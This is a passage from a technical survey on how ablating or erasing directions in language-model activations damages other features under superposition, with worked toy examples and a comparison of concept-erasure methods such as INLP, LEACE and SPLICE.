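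If there are four features per dimension, removing one feature takes a total of 3 units of squared length from the others at any width, as much as deleting three of them completely. At width 64, 255 features share this loss and each loses about 1.2 per cent. At width 4,096, 16,383 features share it and each loses about 0.018 per cent. The total damage is the same in a wide stream, but each feature loses less, so the damage is less likely to push any one reading across a threshold.

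Removing a random direction damages features even without superposition. If m orthogonal features span the stream, their losses add up to exactly 1, or 1/m each on average. Removing one feature's exact direction, by contrast, takes nothing from the others.

| Feature directions | Removed direction | Total loss | Loss per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, n = m | One feature's own | 0 from the others | 0 |
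| Orthogonal, n = m | Random | 1 from all features | 1/m on average |
| Tight frame, n > m | One feature's own | n/m − 1 from the others | About 1/m if n is much larger than m |
| Tight frame, n > m | Random | n/m from all features | 1/m on average |

Removing a matched random subspace gives a good estimate of the average collateral loss when there is a lot of superposition. Without superposition, it overestimates that loss because it removes parts of features that an accurate ablation would leave intact.

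A poor estimate of a feature's direction causes damage even when the features are orthogonal. If orthogonal features fill the stream and the estimated direction has a cosine of c with the true one, removing it takes a total of 1 − c² units from the other features. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the two difference-of-means directions had a cosine of 0.82 with each other. If two estimates differ from the true direction only by independent noise, their cosine with each other is about c², so removing such an estimate would take about 0.18 units from the other features and leave 18 per cent of the target in place. For the regression directions, whose cosine was 0.29, the same calculation gives 0.71.

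### The triangle after a projection

The damage to individual features can vary around the average. For example, Ivanitskiy and colleagues use three directions for colours, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). Removing the red direction deletes the first coordinate, so red loses all of its squared length. Green becomes (0, 0.87) and blue becomes (0, −0.87), so each loses (1/2)², or 25 per cent, of its squared length. The average loss across the three colours is k/m = 1/2.

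The projection also changes the angle between the remaining features, green and blue, which started 120 degrees apart and now point in opposite directions. When only green is active, with value 1, the readings change as follows.

| Readout | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red | −0.5 | 0 |
| Green | 1 | 0.75 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.75 |

The green reading falls by a quarter, and the interference on blue grows by half. A ReLU still removes the negative reading on blue, so the readouts identify the correct colour, but more weakly.

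The ablation does more damage to an equal mixture of green and blue, erasing it entirely even though it contains no red. With green and blue both at value 1, their sum is (−1, 0), which is exactly minus the red direction. Before the ablation, the green and blue readouts each return 0.5. The projection moves the state to (0, 0), which is also the state for black, so both readouts drop to zero.

### The pentagon after a projection

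With five features in a plane, the losses are less even. Suppose the directions A to E are arranged in order around a regular pentagon, and A is removed. Its neighbours, B and E, each have an overlap of 0.31 with A and lose about 9.5 per cent of their squared length. C and D each have an overlap of −0.81 with A and lose about 65.5 per cent. As fractions, these four losses add up to n/m − 1 = 5/2 − 1 = 1.5.

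B and C were 72 degrees apart but now point in the same direction, and C is much shorter than B. Suppose C is the only active feature, with value 1.

| Readout | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.81 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| C | 1 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.31 | −0.35 |
| E | −0.81 | −0.56 |

After the experimenter removes A, the strongest reading is on B, even though only C is present. A later component that acts on the strongest reading would therefore respond as if B were present. In this example, the only connection between the three features is that they share a plane, but an experimenter who saw this change might well conclude that A helps the model tell B and C apart.

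### Why an inactive target doesn't protect the others

In both examples the ablation changed the stream even though the target's value was zero. This happens because projecting out w_j subtracts (h·w_j)w_j, and h·w_j includes the interference from every active feature that overlaps with w_j. Deleting only the term f_jw_j from the sum that makes up the stream would change nothing when f_j is zero.

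*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) distinguishes removing some of the contributions that components add to the residual stream from projecting out a subspace. Projection also removes the part of each remaining contribution that lies in the subspace. The two operations give the same result for all possible values of the contributions only if the remaining directions are orthogonal to the subspace.

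Some weight edits delete a single term. An attention head writes Wa into the stream, where W is the head's output matrix and a is a vector of its internal activations. Replacing W with W(I − uuᵀ), for a unit vector u in the space of a, removes only the term (Wu)(u·a) and leaves unchanged the contributions that other components have already made. Replacing W with (I − P)W instead projects everything the head writes, including any other features in that output.

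### What happens to a fixed readout's interference

The signal and the interference shrink at different rates. A readout along w_i picks up feature j with weight w_i·w_j before the ablation and

w_i·w_j − (Pw_i)·(Pw_j)

after it. For a tight frame, a further derivation from the definitions gives the size of all these terms together. The squared weights for all the features add up to w_iᵀ(I − P)WWᵀ(I − P)w_i = (n/m)(1 − q_i). The feature's own weight is 1 − q_i, so subtracting its square leaves a total squared interference of

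(1 − q_i)(n/m − 1 + q_i).

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the ratio of signal variance to interference variance falls from 1/(n/m − 1) to (1 − q_i)/(n/m − 1 + q_i). In the triangle, green's ratio falls from 2 to 1.

With four features per dimension, the ratio starts at 0.33. Removing a subspace of rank 32 at width 128 causes an average loss of 25 per cent, which lowers the ratio to 0.23. Removing one direction at width 64 causes an average loss of 1.6 per cent, which lowers it only to 0.326. This is a small disturbance for a feature with an average share of the damage. Whether it changes behaviour depends on how close the readings already were to a threshold and how many of them move together.

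### Attenuation and lost information

A reading can weaken without the information being lost. Two states h_a and h_b become identical after an ablation only if (I − P)(h_a − h_b) = 0, meaning their difference lies entirely in the removed subspace. Otherwise some readout can still distinguish them, even if the model's own readout does not.

In the triangle, a new readout can repair some of the damage from ablating the red direction, but not all of it. The ablation reduces the reading for green alone from 1 to 0.75, and multiplying by 4/3 before applying the ReLU restores it exactly. The same correction works for blue alone. An equal mixture of green and blue differs from black only along the red direction, so no readout can distinguish the mixture from black after the ablation.

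In the pentagon, removing A leaves a single number. Whether that number identifies the active feature depends on which values the features can take. If they can take any positive value, 0.59 could come from C alone with value 1 or B alone with value 0.62. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and at most one is active, then B, C, D and E give 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95, and thresholds can identify each of them.

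A new linear readout gains less than one might expect. For uncorrelated features of equal variance in a tight frame, the best linear readout explains m/n of a feature's variance before the ablation. After it, the best linear readout for the new activations explains

(m/n)(1 − q_i),

which also follows directly from the definitions. Refitting therefore leaves the explained variance lower by exactly the fraction q_i. It corrects the scale of the reading but can't remove the extra interference. To recover more, a readout has to exploit sparsity, as the thresholds do in the pentagon.

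*Analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit using the Restricted Isometry Property* (Davenport and Wakin, 2009), a signal processing paper, gives conditions under which sparse combinations survive projection. Orthogonal matching pursuit is an algorithm that finds the active directions in a sum one at a time. After finding each one, it projects the sum onto the space perpendicular to all the directions found so far, which is the same operation as ablating those features. The algorithm can only work if the remaining features survive these projections.

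The restricted isometry property limits how much a projection can take from the other features. It holds at order K with constant δ if every combination of up to K feature directions has a squared length between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the sum of its squared coefficients. After r of the directions are projected out, any combination of up to K − r of the others still has a squared length of at least 1 − δ/(1 − δ) times that sum. With δ = 0.1, this is at least about 89 per cent. Two inputs with s active features each, not counting the removed ones, differ along at most 2s of the remaining directions, so they remain distinguishable as long as 2s + r is at most K.

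Davenport and Wakin also bound the error in the readings when the readouts are left unchanged. If the condition holds at order 6 with δ = 0.1, one direction is removed, and four other features are active at value 1, then every reading of a surviving feature stays within 0.22 of its true value. A threshold at 0.5 would then identify the active features without refitting.

This guarantee doesn't cover narrow streams. For unit vectors, the constant at order 2 is the largest overlap between any pair. With 256 features at width 64, that overlap is at least 0.108, so no arrangement of the directions can reach δ = 0.1, even for pairs. The triangle fails in a more basic way because its three directions add up to zero, which is why green and blue together cancelled when red was removed. A particular ablation may still preserve the remaining information when the condition fails, but there is no general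 guarantee that it will.

Experiments with fixed and refitted readouts measure different things. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), the experimenters fitted decoders for two quantities to a network's responses. To test whether one decoder relied on the other quantity's subspace, they removed that subspace and, without refitting the decoder, measured the rise in its error on 1,800 held-out stimuli. The paper notes that this rise measures the decoder's reliance on the subspace, but doesn't show whether a refitted decoder could recover the quantity.

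During an ablation, the model's later layers are like the fixed decoder, because their weights are fitted to the original activations and are not retrained. Attenuation alone can therefore change the model's behaviour, even if a new probe could easily decode every surviving feature.

### Clustered features

A tight frame fixes the average loss but not how the loss is spread across features. Suppose a stream of width m = 64 has n = 128 features. If every pair had about the same overlap, removing one feature would take about 0.8 per cent from each of the other 127. If the features instead form 64 antipodal pairs, removing one deletes its partner and leaves the other 126 intact. Both arrangements are tight frames with the same total loss, n/m − 1 = 1.

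For any set of unit directions, tight or not, the total cost of removing feature i follows from its dimensionality, which Shi and colleagues call its capacity, C_i. The other features lose 1/C_i − 1. In the shapes from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, this comes to:

| Shape | Capacity | Total loss to the other features | Number of features that share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3/4 | 0.33 | 3 |
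| Triangle | 2/3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Antipodal pair | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 2/5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Square antiprism | 3/8 | 1.67 | 7 |

Because these shapes occupy orthogonal subspaces, the damage stays inside one shape and doesn't depend on the width of the stream. Removing one corner of a triangle takes 25 per cent from each of the other two whether the stream has 16 dimensions or 4,096. In a more general analysis by Ivanov and colleagues, components of features interact only within a shared eigenspace of WWᵀ.

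A wide stream does not protect a feature's close neighbours. Removing a random direction from a stream of width 4,096 takes about 0.024 per cent from each feature on average. As a control, this would hardly affect a neighbour that the real ablation cuts by a quarter. If related features cluster, as they did in the networks of Prieto and colleagues, such a control misses the damage where it is likely to be greatest.

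Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. A model may reuse dimensions for unrelated features that rarely occur together, or it may place related features in a common subspace because their arrangement is useful, as with the days of the week. Damage to a neighbouring feature is plainly a side effect only in the first case. In the second, deleting "Monday" and disturbing "Tuesday" may both be part of disrupting one representation of the week.

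### Activations with unequal variance

The fraction k/m describes the loss from feature directions. The amount that an ablation removes from the activations also depends on how active the features are. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the stream, the variance lost by projecting out a subspace is

tr(PΣ),

and its share of the total is tr(PΣ)/tr(Σ). This equals k/m for every subspace only if the variance is the same in all directions. That would be true of uncorrelated features with equal variance in a tight frame, but it isn't generally true of trained models.

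Suppose half the variance of a 64-dimensional stream lies along one direction and the other 63 share the rest equally. Removing that direction takes 50 per cent of the variance, and removing any one of the others takes 0.8 per cent. The average for a random direction is still 1.6 per cent, since the expected value of P is (k/m)I.

The variance an ablation removes isn't necessarily collateral loss, even when it is a large share of the total. For uncorrelated features with variances σ_i², the removed variance is the sum of σ_i²q_i. In a tight frame of 256 features at width 64, where the target has a variance of 10 and every other feature a variance of 1, removing the target's direction removes 13 of the total variance of 265, 10 from the target and 3 from the others. Removing a random direction removes about 4.1 on average, of which about 4 comes from the other features. Ablating the target's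 direction therefore removes about three times as much variance as the random control, but less from the other features. If the same extra variance came from many correlated features that share the direction, most of it would be collateral loss. These cases can't be distinguished by the total removed variance, tr(PΣ), alone.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compared its fitted subspace with a random one of the same rank in a stream of width 5,120, and the random subspace had 0.7 per cent of the fitted one's effect. The paper notes that a random subspace of rank k in a stream of width m holds a share of the squared norm of order k/m, while the fitted one holds much more. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the importance of this particular subspace from the importance of any subspace that the model uses heavily. The paper didn't run a control matched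 for usage, and its random results all came from one draw.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports a similar gap across 29 language models and 17 concepts. Removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept by 66.3 per cent on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for random directions. The random figure is about 1/m, as chance predicts, so it shrinks as models get wider. Henry does not treat the ratio of the two figures as an effect size, because it would grow with width even if the effect of removing the concept direction stayed the same.

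Plain projection also removes the average activation along the subspace. If the stream has mean μ, its expected loss of squared norm is tr(PΣ) + ‖Pμ‖², so removing a direction along which activations barely vary can still change the state a great deal. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* avoids this by removing only the deviation from the mean, h′ = h − P(h − μ). The readings then stay near their usual levels, but the feature directions still lose the same fractions q_i.

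### Ablation at every layer

The arithmetic so far applies to a single layer, but many experiments remove one direction throughout the model. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes a common version in which the researcher computes a difference of means for each layer, selects one of the resulting directions, and projects it out at all token positions in all layers.

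Repeating the same projection does no further damage to what is already in the stream, because (I − P)(I − P) = I − P. If a layer then adds a vector u, the next projection gives h′ + (I − P)u, so each new contribution loses its component in the subspace once. The stream never has more than m − k usable dimensions, and features computed by later layers also lose a fraction k/m on average. If the projection were applied at only one layer, those later features would be written in full.

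Removing a different subspace at each layer accumulates damage to features that were written early. If the L subspaces are independent and random, a feature present before the first removal keeps on average (1 − k/m)^L of its squared length after all of them. For rank 8 and four layers, the loss is 41 per cent at width 64 and 0.8 per cent at width 4,096. Directions for one concept in successive layers are not independent, so the loss in a real experiment will usually be smaller.

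By contrast, a single direction used at every layer may fit some layers badly. Henry tracked concept directions through the ranges of layers in which they form and found an average cosine of 0.285 between the directions at the first and last layers of a range. At that cosine, removing the final direction at the first layer takes only about 8 per cent of the squared length of the direction found there. It still takes an average of 1/m of the squared length of the other features, so the collateral damage is the usual amount even though little of the target is removed.

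Henry also tested ablation at one or several points in three models. For the 15 concepts tested in Pythia-6.9B and the 11 in GPT-2 XL, ablating all of a concept's points together never reduced the final separation more than ablating the best single point. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating them together reduced it more for 13 of 16 concepts. The Pythia and GPT-2 results may occur because an early ablation shifts the later activations, so that directions estimated in the intact model no longer fit. Henry's data can't distinguish this from a real interaction between the points.

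### Normalisation

The rescaling before each read can offset some of the attenuation or make a change larger. In the common version called RMSNorm, the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. If an ablation removes a share s of the squared norm, the rescaling multiplies everything that remains by 1/√(1 − s). A readout along w_i then returns

(1 − q_i)/√(1 − s)

times its original contribution from feature i. This is another derivation from the definitions.

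For a random subspace, s and q_i are both about k/m, so the reading falls to roughly √(1 − k/m) of its former value. At rank 32 and width 128, that is 0.87 instead of 0.75. But if the removed direction holds half of the squared norm, as a heavily used direction might, the surviving components grow by a factor of 1.41. A feature that lost 1.6 per cent of its squared length would then produce a 39 per cent larger reading, and a model component that reads it could start responding to readings that used to fall below its threshold. The factor also varies between inputs, because s does.

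Normalisation also passes the effects of an ablation on to unedited components. In the usual design, a layer's attention head writes to the stream before its MLP reads it, so ablating the head changes the MLP's input and therefore its output. Khemais derives a first-order estimate of this change, which is the deleted vector multiplied by the derivative of the combined normalisation and MLP step. If the curvature of that step is bounded, the estimate's error grows at most with the square of the deleted vector's length.

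Khemais then measured this interaction in small transformers that had learned a synthetic task. Across 39 ablation configurations, a simple additive model predicted the edited network's behaviour less accurately when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 configurations suggested a clean cut-off below which the additive model could be trusted, but the next 25 did not fit it.

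## Concept-erasure methods and the information they remove by accident

The derivations above start from a known subspace, but an experimenter usually starts from labelled texts and wants to remove whatever in the activations predicts the label. Methods for doing this are called concept-erasure methods. Much of the work aims at fairness, such as stopping a system that screens job applications from using gender, but interpretability researchers use the same methods to ablate a concept and see how the model's behaviour changes. The methods differ in how many dimensions they remove and how they adjust what remains, and both choices affect features other than the erased concept.

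### Removing one probe after another

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, builds the removed subspace step by step:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the classifier's weight vectors out of every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and repeat, stopping when the classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest label.

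INLP usually needs more than one pass to remove a concept. In the French and dog example, removing the regression probe's direction left one dimension, in which part of the French feature was mixed with the dog feature. A second probe can still predict French from that dimension, though less accurately, so INLP removes it too, and with it all that was left of both features.

Each INLP pass can remove one direction per label, so t passes on a property with K labels remove up to tK dimensions. In a tight frame, the average feature then loses a fraction of up to tK/m. For a property with 12 labels, six passes could remove all 64 dimensions of a stream of width 64.

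### Amnesic probing and its random control

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. The version of BERT they studied has a width of 768. They removed a property from the last layer's activations, passed the result to the unchanged word-prediction layer and measured its accuracy. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

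| Property | Directions removed | Share of the stream | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 96% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 585 | 76% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 264 | 34% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 133 | 17% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 4.7% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 2.9% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

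Without any removal, accuracy was about 94 per cent. For coarse part-of-speech tags, INLP lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than 5, so most of the loss depended on which directions were removed. For dependency labels, which mark each word's grammatical role, removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy by 82 points and INLP lowered it by 87, so little of the loss can be attributed to INLP's choice of directions.

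Probes identified phrase boundaries from the activations with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, against about 59 per cent for guessing, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the model wasn't using it at that layer. Across the six properties, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it hurt word prediction.

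These results come from texts in which BERT can see the word it has to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, INLP removed a nominal 820 directions for dependency labels, more than the stream has. Both INLP and the random control then left an accuracy of 4.7 per cent, because no information remained in the stream.

A second control tested whether the damage came only from losing the property. Elazar and colleagues attached a learned code for the correct label to each ablated activation and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3 per cent for coarse part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8 per cent for dependency labels. Adding the same code to intact activations gave about 97 to 98 per cent, so the dependency ablation had clearly destroyed other information too. A good recovery is weaker evidence that an ablation removed only the property, because a retrained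 layer can compensate for weakened readings in a way the original layer can't.

### When the probe uses the wrong feature

INLP relies on each probe to find the concept's own features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can fail to do this even in very favourable conditions. They assume that:

- the concept and the model's main task have separate coordinates, so their directions don't overlap at all;
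- the concept's coordinates alone are enough to classify every training example correctly;
- among the examples closest to the boundary of the ideal probe, the task coordinates also separate the two concept classes.

Kumar and colleagues then consider a max-margin probe, the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Under mild conditions, logistic regression approaches this classifier when trained long enough on perfectly separable data. They prove that the probe gives some weight to the task coordinates, although this does not improve its accuracy.

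Four texts are enough to show why. Let the first coordinate represent the concept and the second the task.

| Text | Concept label | Activation | After one INLP pass | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | Yes | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| C | No | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| D | No | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |

A probe along (1, 0) uses only the concept and classifies all four texts correctly, with a distance of 1 from the boundary to the nearest text. A probe along (0.71, 0.71) also classifies all four correctly, with a distance of 1.41. The distance is larger because texts A and C, which are closest to the first probe's boundary, happen to differ in their task coordinate as well.

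INLP therefore removes the direction (0.71, 0.71) first. Texts A and C, which had opposite task values, are both projected to the origin, so their task values can no longer be recovered. The concept is still readable for B and D. The second pass removes the remaining dimension, which destroys the task feature.

Removing the first coordinate would have erased the concept without affecting the task. The task feature is correlated with the concept only over the two texts nearest the boundary, not over all four. Kumar and colleagues proved that the damage from the first pass is irreversible, and that enough further passes can destroy everything in the representation.

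In experiments on four datasets, covering natural language inference, sentiment analysis, the detection of mentions in tweets, and a synthetic task, INLP removed more of the task features as the correlation between concept and task rose, until the task classifier was guessing at random. When INLP was applied to classifiers that didn't use the concept at all, the resulting classifier either used the concept or was less accurate, whatever the correlation. This is a telling test of amnesic probing because removing an unused concept should have no effect, yet INLP had one.

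In the four-text example, the damage comes from the experimenter's choice of texts rather than from superposition, since the feature directions are perpendicular. In the French and dog example, the damage comes from the directions in which the model writes its features, and it would occur even if French texts mentioned dogs no more often than English ones. Choosing better-balanced texts can therefore reduce the damage in the four-text example but not in the French and dog example. A wider stream reduces the unavoidable overlap between features, but it does not correct a probe that has picked up the task feature.

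### The smallest edit that erases a concept

INLP's passes are unnecessary if the aim is only to defeat linear probes. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. For any convex loss, Jensen's inequality implies that a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high on the individual activations as it would be if each were replaced by its class mean. If the means are equal, this replacement gives the classifier the same input for every class, so it can't beat a constant guess. If the means differ, some linear classifier can exploit the difference.

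Equal class means are equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the labels. Write Σ_XZ for the matrix of covariances between each coordinate of the stream and each label. An edit h′ = Ph + b changes it to PΣ_XZ, so the concept is linearly erased if and only if

PΣ_XZ = 0.

P is the matrix that produces the edited stream, as is usual in papers on erasure, so ordinary ablation has P = I − UUᵀ.

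With K labels, Σ_XZ has rank at most K − 1, and removing that many dimensions is enough. In the four-text example, the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so removing one dimension is enough. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags, their method removed 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 dimensions after 20 passes, and probes could still partly recover the tags.

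The condition fixes what P deletes, but not what it does with everything else. The simplest choice for a yes-or-no label is to project orthogonally along the difference of class means, a method known as mean projection. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, instead makes the average squared change to the activations as small as possible. It does this in three steps:

1. Rescale the centred activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 ("whitening").
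2. Remove the directions that covary with the labels by orthogonal projection.
3. Undo the rescaling.

After whitening, the remaining directions are uncorrelated with the removed ones, so a linear edit can't use them to recover any more of what was lost. Undoing the whitening turns the orthogonal projection into an oblique one, which moves each activation onto the remaining subspace at an angle. Belrose and colleagues proved that this edit is the smallest under every norm that comes from an inner product, not just the Euclidean one.

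For a single label, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − [r·(h − μ)]s, with r = Σ⁻¹s / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s),

where s is the covariance of the stream with the label, Σ is the covariance matrix of the stream (taken to be invertible) and μ is its mean. The vector s points along the difference of class means, and r points along the least-squares regression probe. LEACE therefore measures the concept with the regression probe and subtracts it along the difference of means. The two ways of finding a "French direction" turn out to be the two halves of one edit.

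### What the oblique edit saves

Suppose the French and dog features vary independently. The difference of means is then (1, 0), and the matching regression readout is (1, −0.75). For the stream h = (2.6, 0.8), with a mean of zero for simplicity, the readout returns 2, so

h′ = (2.6, 0.8) − 2 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0.8).

This is exactly the dog contribution. The orthogonal projection gave (0, 0.8), so a readout along the dog direction lost 36 per cent of that contribution. If both features have a variance of 1, the average squared edit is 1.36 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE. Belrose and colleagues give a similar two-dimensional example in which the average squared edits are 2 and 1, respectively.

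LEACE removes a target feature without collateral loss when the features are uncorrelated and their directions are linearly independent, however many there are and however much their directions overlap. The regression readout for the target is then perpendicular to the directions of all the other features.

But the directions can be linearly independent only if n is no larger than m. For uncorrelated features of equal variance in a tight frame, the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, so whitening only changes the scale. LEACE then reduces to ordinary projection along w_j, and the other features lose the same total of n/m − 1 as before. The oblique edit prevents damage only from overlap that superposition does not require. Trained models have unequal variances and correlated features, so they presumably fall between these two cases.

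### Keeping the mean

The term μ in the formula keeps the average activation where it was. Belrose and colleagues derived it by splitting the average squared edit into two parts: the change in the deviations from the mean, and the squared length of the shift in the mean. The second part can always be made zero, and any other value makes the edit larger. Later layers have weights fitted to the usual mean, so shifting it would disturb them on every input, including inputs unrelated to the concept.

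Because LEACE preserves the mean, erasing a feature that is either on or off leaves every text with an intermediate value. Suppose half the texts are French, with a French value of 2, and the rest have a value of 0. LEACE gives every text the average value of 1. A component that responds to values above 0.8 would then treat every text as French, while one with a threshold of 1.5 would treat none as French. Neither response shows what the model does with a text of unknown language, because no real text has a French value of 1.

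Oblique projections can also lengthen vectors, which orthogonal ones never do. In some models, LEACE made activations at certain layers grow until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever the edit would have raised the total variance. The blend still satisfies PΣ_XZ = 0, because any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy this condition also satisfies it.

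### LEACE in language models

In BERT, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time. LEACE's effect was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11, whereas INLP's was largest at layer 6. They argue that the effect of removing hundreds of dimensions can't be attributed to the concept. An experimenter would also draw different conclusions from the two methods about where the model uses parts of speech, so the problem goes beyond exaggerated effect sizes.

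They then erased the tags from the input of every layer in seven larger models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted each layer's edit on activations that had already passed through the edited earlier layers, because an edit fitted to the unedited model might not fully erase the concept. The comparison method was spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection that satisfies the same condition but doesn't preserve the mean. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same rank from every layer, redrawn for each batch of text.

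| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
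| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The numbers are losses in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is, without context.

Random removal had almost no effect on the loss except in Pythia-160M, the narrowest model, where it raised the loss by 0.09. LEACE raised the loss by at least 1 bit in every model, which Belrose and colleagues take as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. SAL raised the loss more than LEACE did in every model. They attribute the extra increase to collateral damage and note that they would have overestimated the importance of the concept if they had used SAL alone.

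The last column suggests that LEACE overestimates it too in some models. In three of the four Pythia models, the loss after LEACE is higher than that of a predictor with no context at all. Missing information alone can't explain this, because a model with no information from the context could still predict from token frequencies. The unedited weights must be processing their altered inputs incorrectly. The LLaMA models' losses stay well below that of the no-context predictor, so their results are easier to interpret. As with other random controls, the random subspaces probably held much less of the activations' variance than the fitted ones.

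A later comparison, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), applied Elazar and colleagues' two controls to the newer methods. In two of its three cases, random removal hurt the main task more than INLP did, so by the logic of amnesic probing, INLP gave no evidence that the model used the property. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE. The model also recovered better after either method than after INLP when it received the correct labels again. The two methods gave very similar results, and the paper recommends starting with mean projection because it needs less computation.

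### Nonlinear erasure needs more dimensions

After linear erasure, a nonlinear probe can still read the concept whenever the classes differ in something other than their means. As the one-axis example showed, a later layer may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) try to remove this information as well. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of activations, not just the mean, as similar as possible across classes. It can start with the dimensions that an orthogonal version of LEACE would remove and then search for more.

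The experimenter chooses how many dimensions to keep. Saillenfest and Lemberger describe this choice as a trade-off between erasing the concept and preserving everything else, and say that no setting is best in general. They report that classifiers trained on the erased embeddings became fairer but performed moderately worse.

They also argue that an orthogonal projection preserves the distances between embeddings. This is exactly true only if the embeddings don't differ within the removed subspace. For other pairs, the projection removes the part of the squared distance that lies in that subspace. If the differences are randomly oriented, this part averages k/m of the squared distance, where k is the number of dimensions removed and m is the width of the stream. In a narrow stream, a method that must remove many dimensions to hide a concept from nonlinear probes will therefore distort the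 rest of the representation considerably.

### Protecting a correlated concept

An experimenter who knows which other concepts matter might try to protect them explicitly. Gender and profession are a common test case because many professions have far more men than women, or the reverse. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and refitting the classifier raised it to 78.1 per cent.

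Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to LEACE's. If Σ_XY is the covariance between the activations and the labels to protect, their method, SPLICE, finds the smallest edit that satisfies

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

A solution exists when the column spaces of Σ_XZ and Σ_XY share no nonzero vector. P would have to both delete and preserve any vector they shared.

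An example with two features in perpendicular directions shows what the protection achieves. Let the stream be (g, p), where g is gender and p is profession, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.6. The stream's covariance is then (1, 0.6) with gender and (0.6, 1) with profession. After erasure, a frozen readout along the profession axis returns the following:

| Method | Profession reading | Covariance with true profession |
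|---|---|---|
| No erasure | p | 1 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.74(p − 0.6g) | 0.47 |
| LEACE | p − 0.6g | 0.64 |
| SPLICE | 1.56(p − 0.6g) | 1 |

All three methods leave the same signal, p − 0.6g, at different scales. This signal is the part of profession that can't be predicted from gender, and it explains 64 per cent of the variance in profession. No linear edit can preserve the other 36 per cent, which is the square of the 0.6 correlation between profession and gender, because any readout that kept it would still be correlated with gender. SPLICE preserves the covariance with profession exactly by scaling up the remaining signal, which also raises the variance of the reading to 1.56.

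Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same subspace, a linear model refitted without regularisation makes identical predictions after either one. The choice between an orthogonal projection, LEACE and SPLICE therefore matters only if the readout is frozen or the refitted model is regularised. The layers above an ablation are frozen, so the choice matters there, but a refit check on a protected concept won't show the difference.

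Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE removed protected attributes with less damage to the main task than LEACE or SAL in their own tests. The tests included a difficult version of the biography task with strongly imbalanced data, and a test of whether a language model keeps factual information about gender when it loses stereotypes.

### Why everything can't be protected at once

SPLICE can protect only a limited number of features. If the features are uncorrelated, the covariance of the stream with feature i points along w_i, so protecting that feature means Pw_i = w_i. Once the protected directions span the stream, only the identity matrix leaves them all unchanged, and it erases nothing. SPLICE can therefore protect at most m − 1 independent directions in an m-dimensional stream. With four features per dimension, the directions of the other features will normally span the whole stream.

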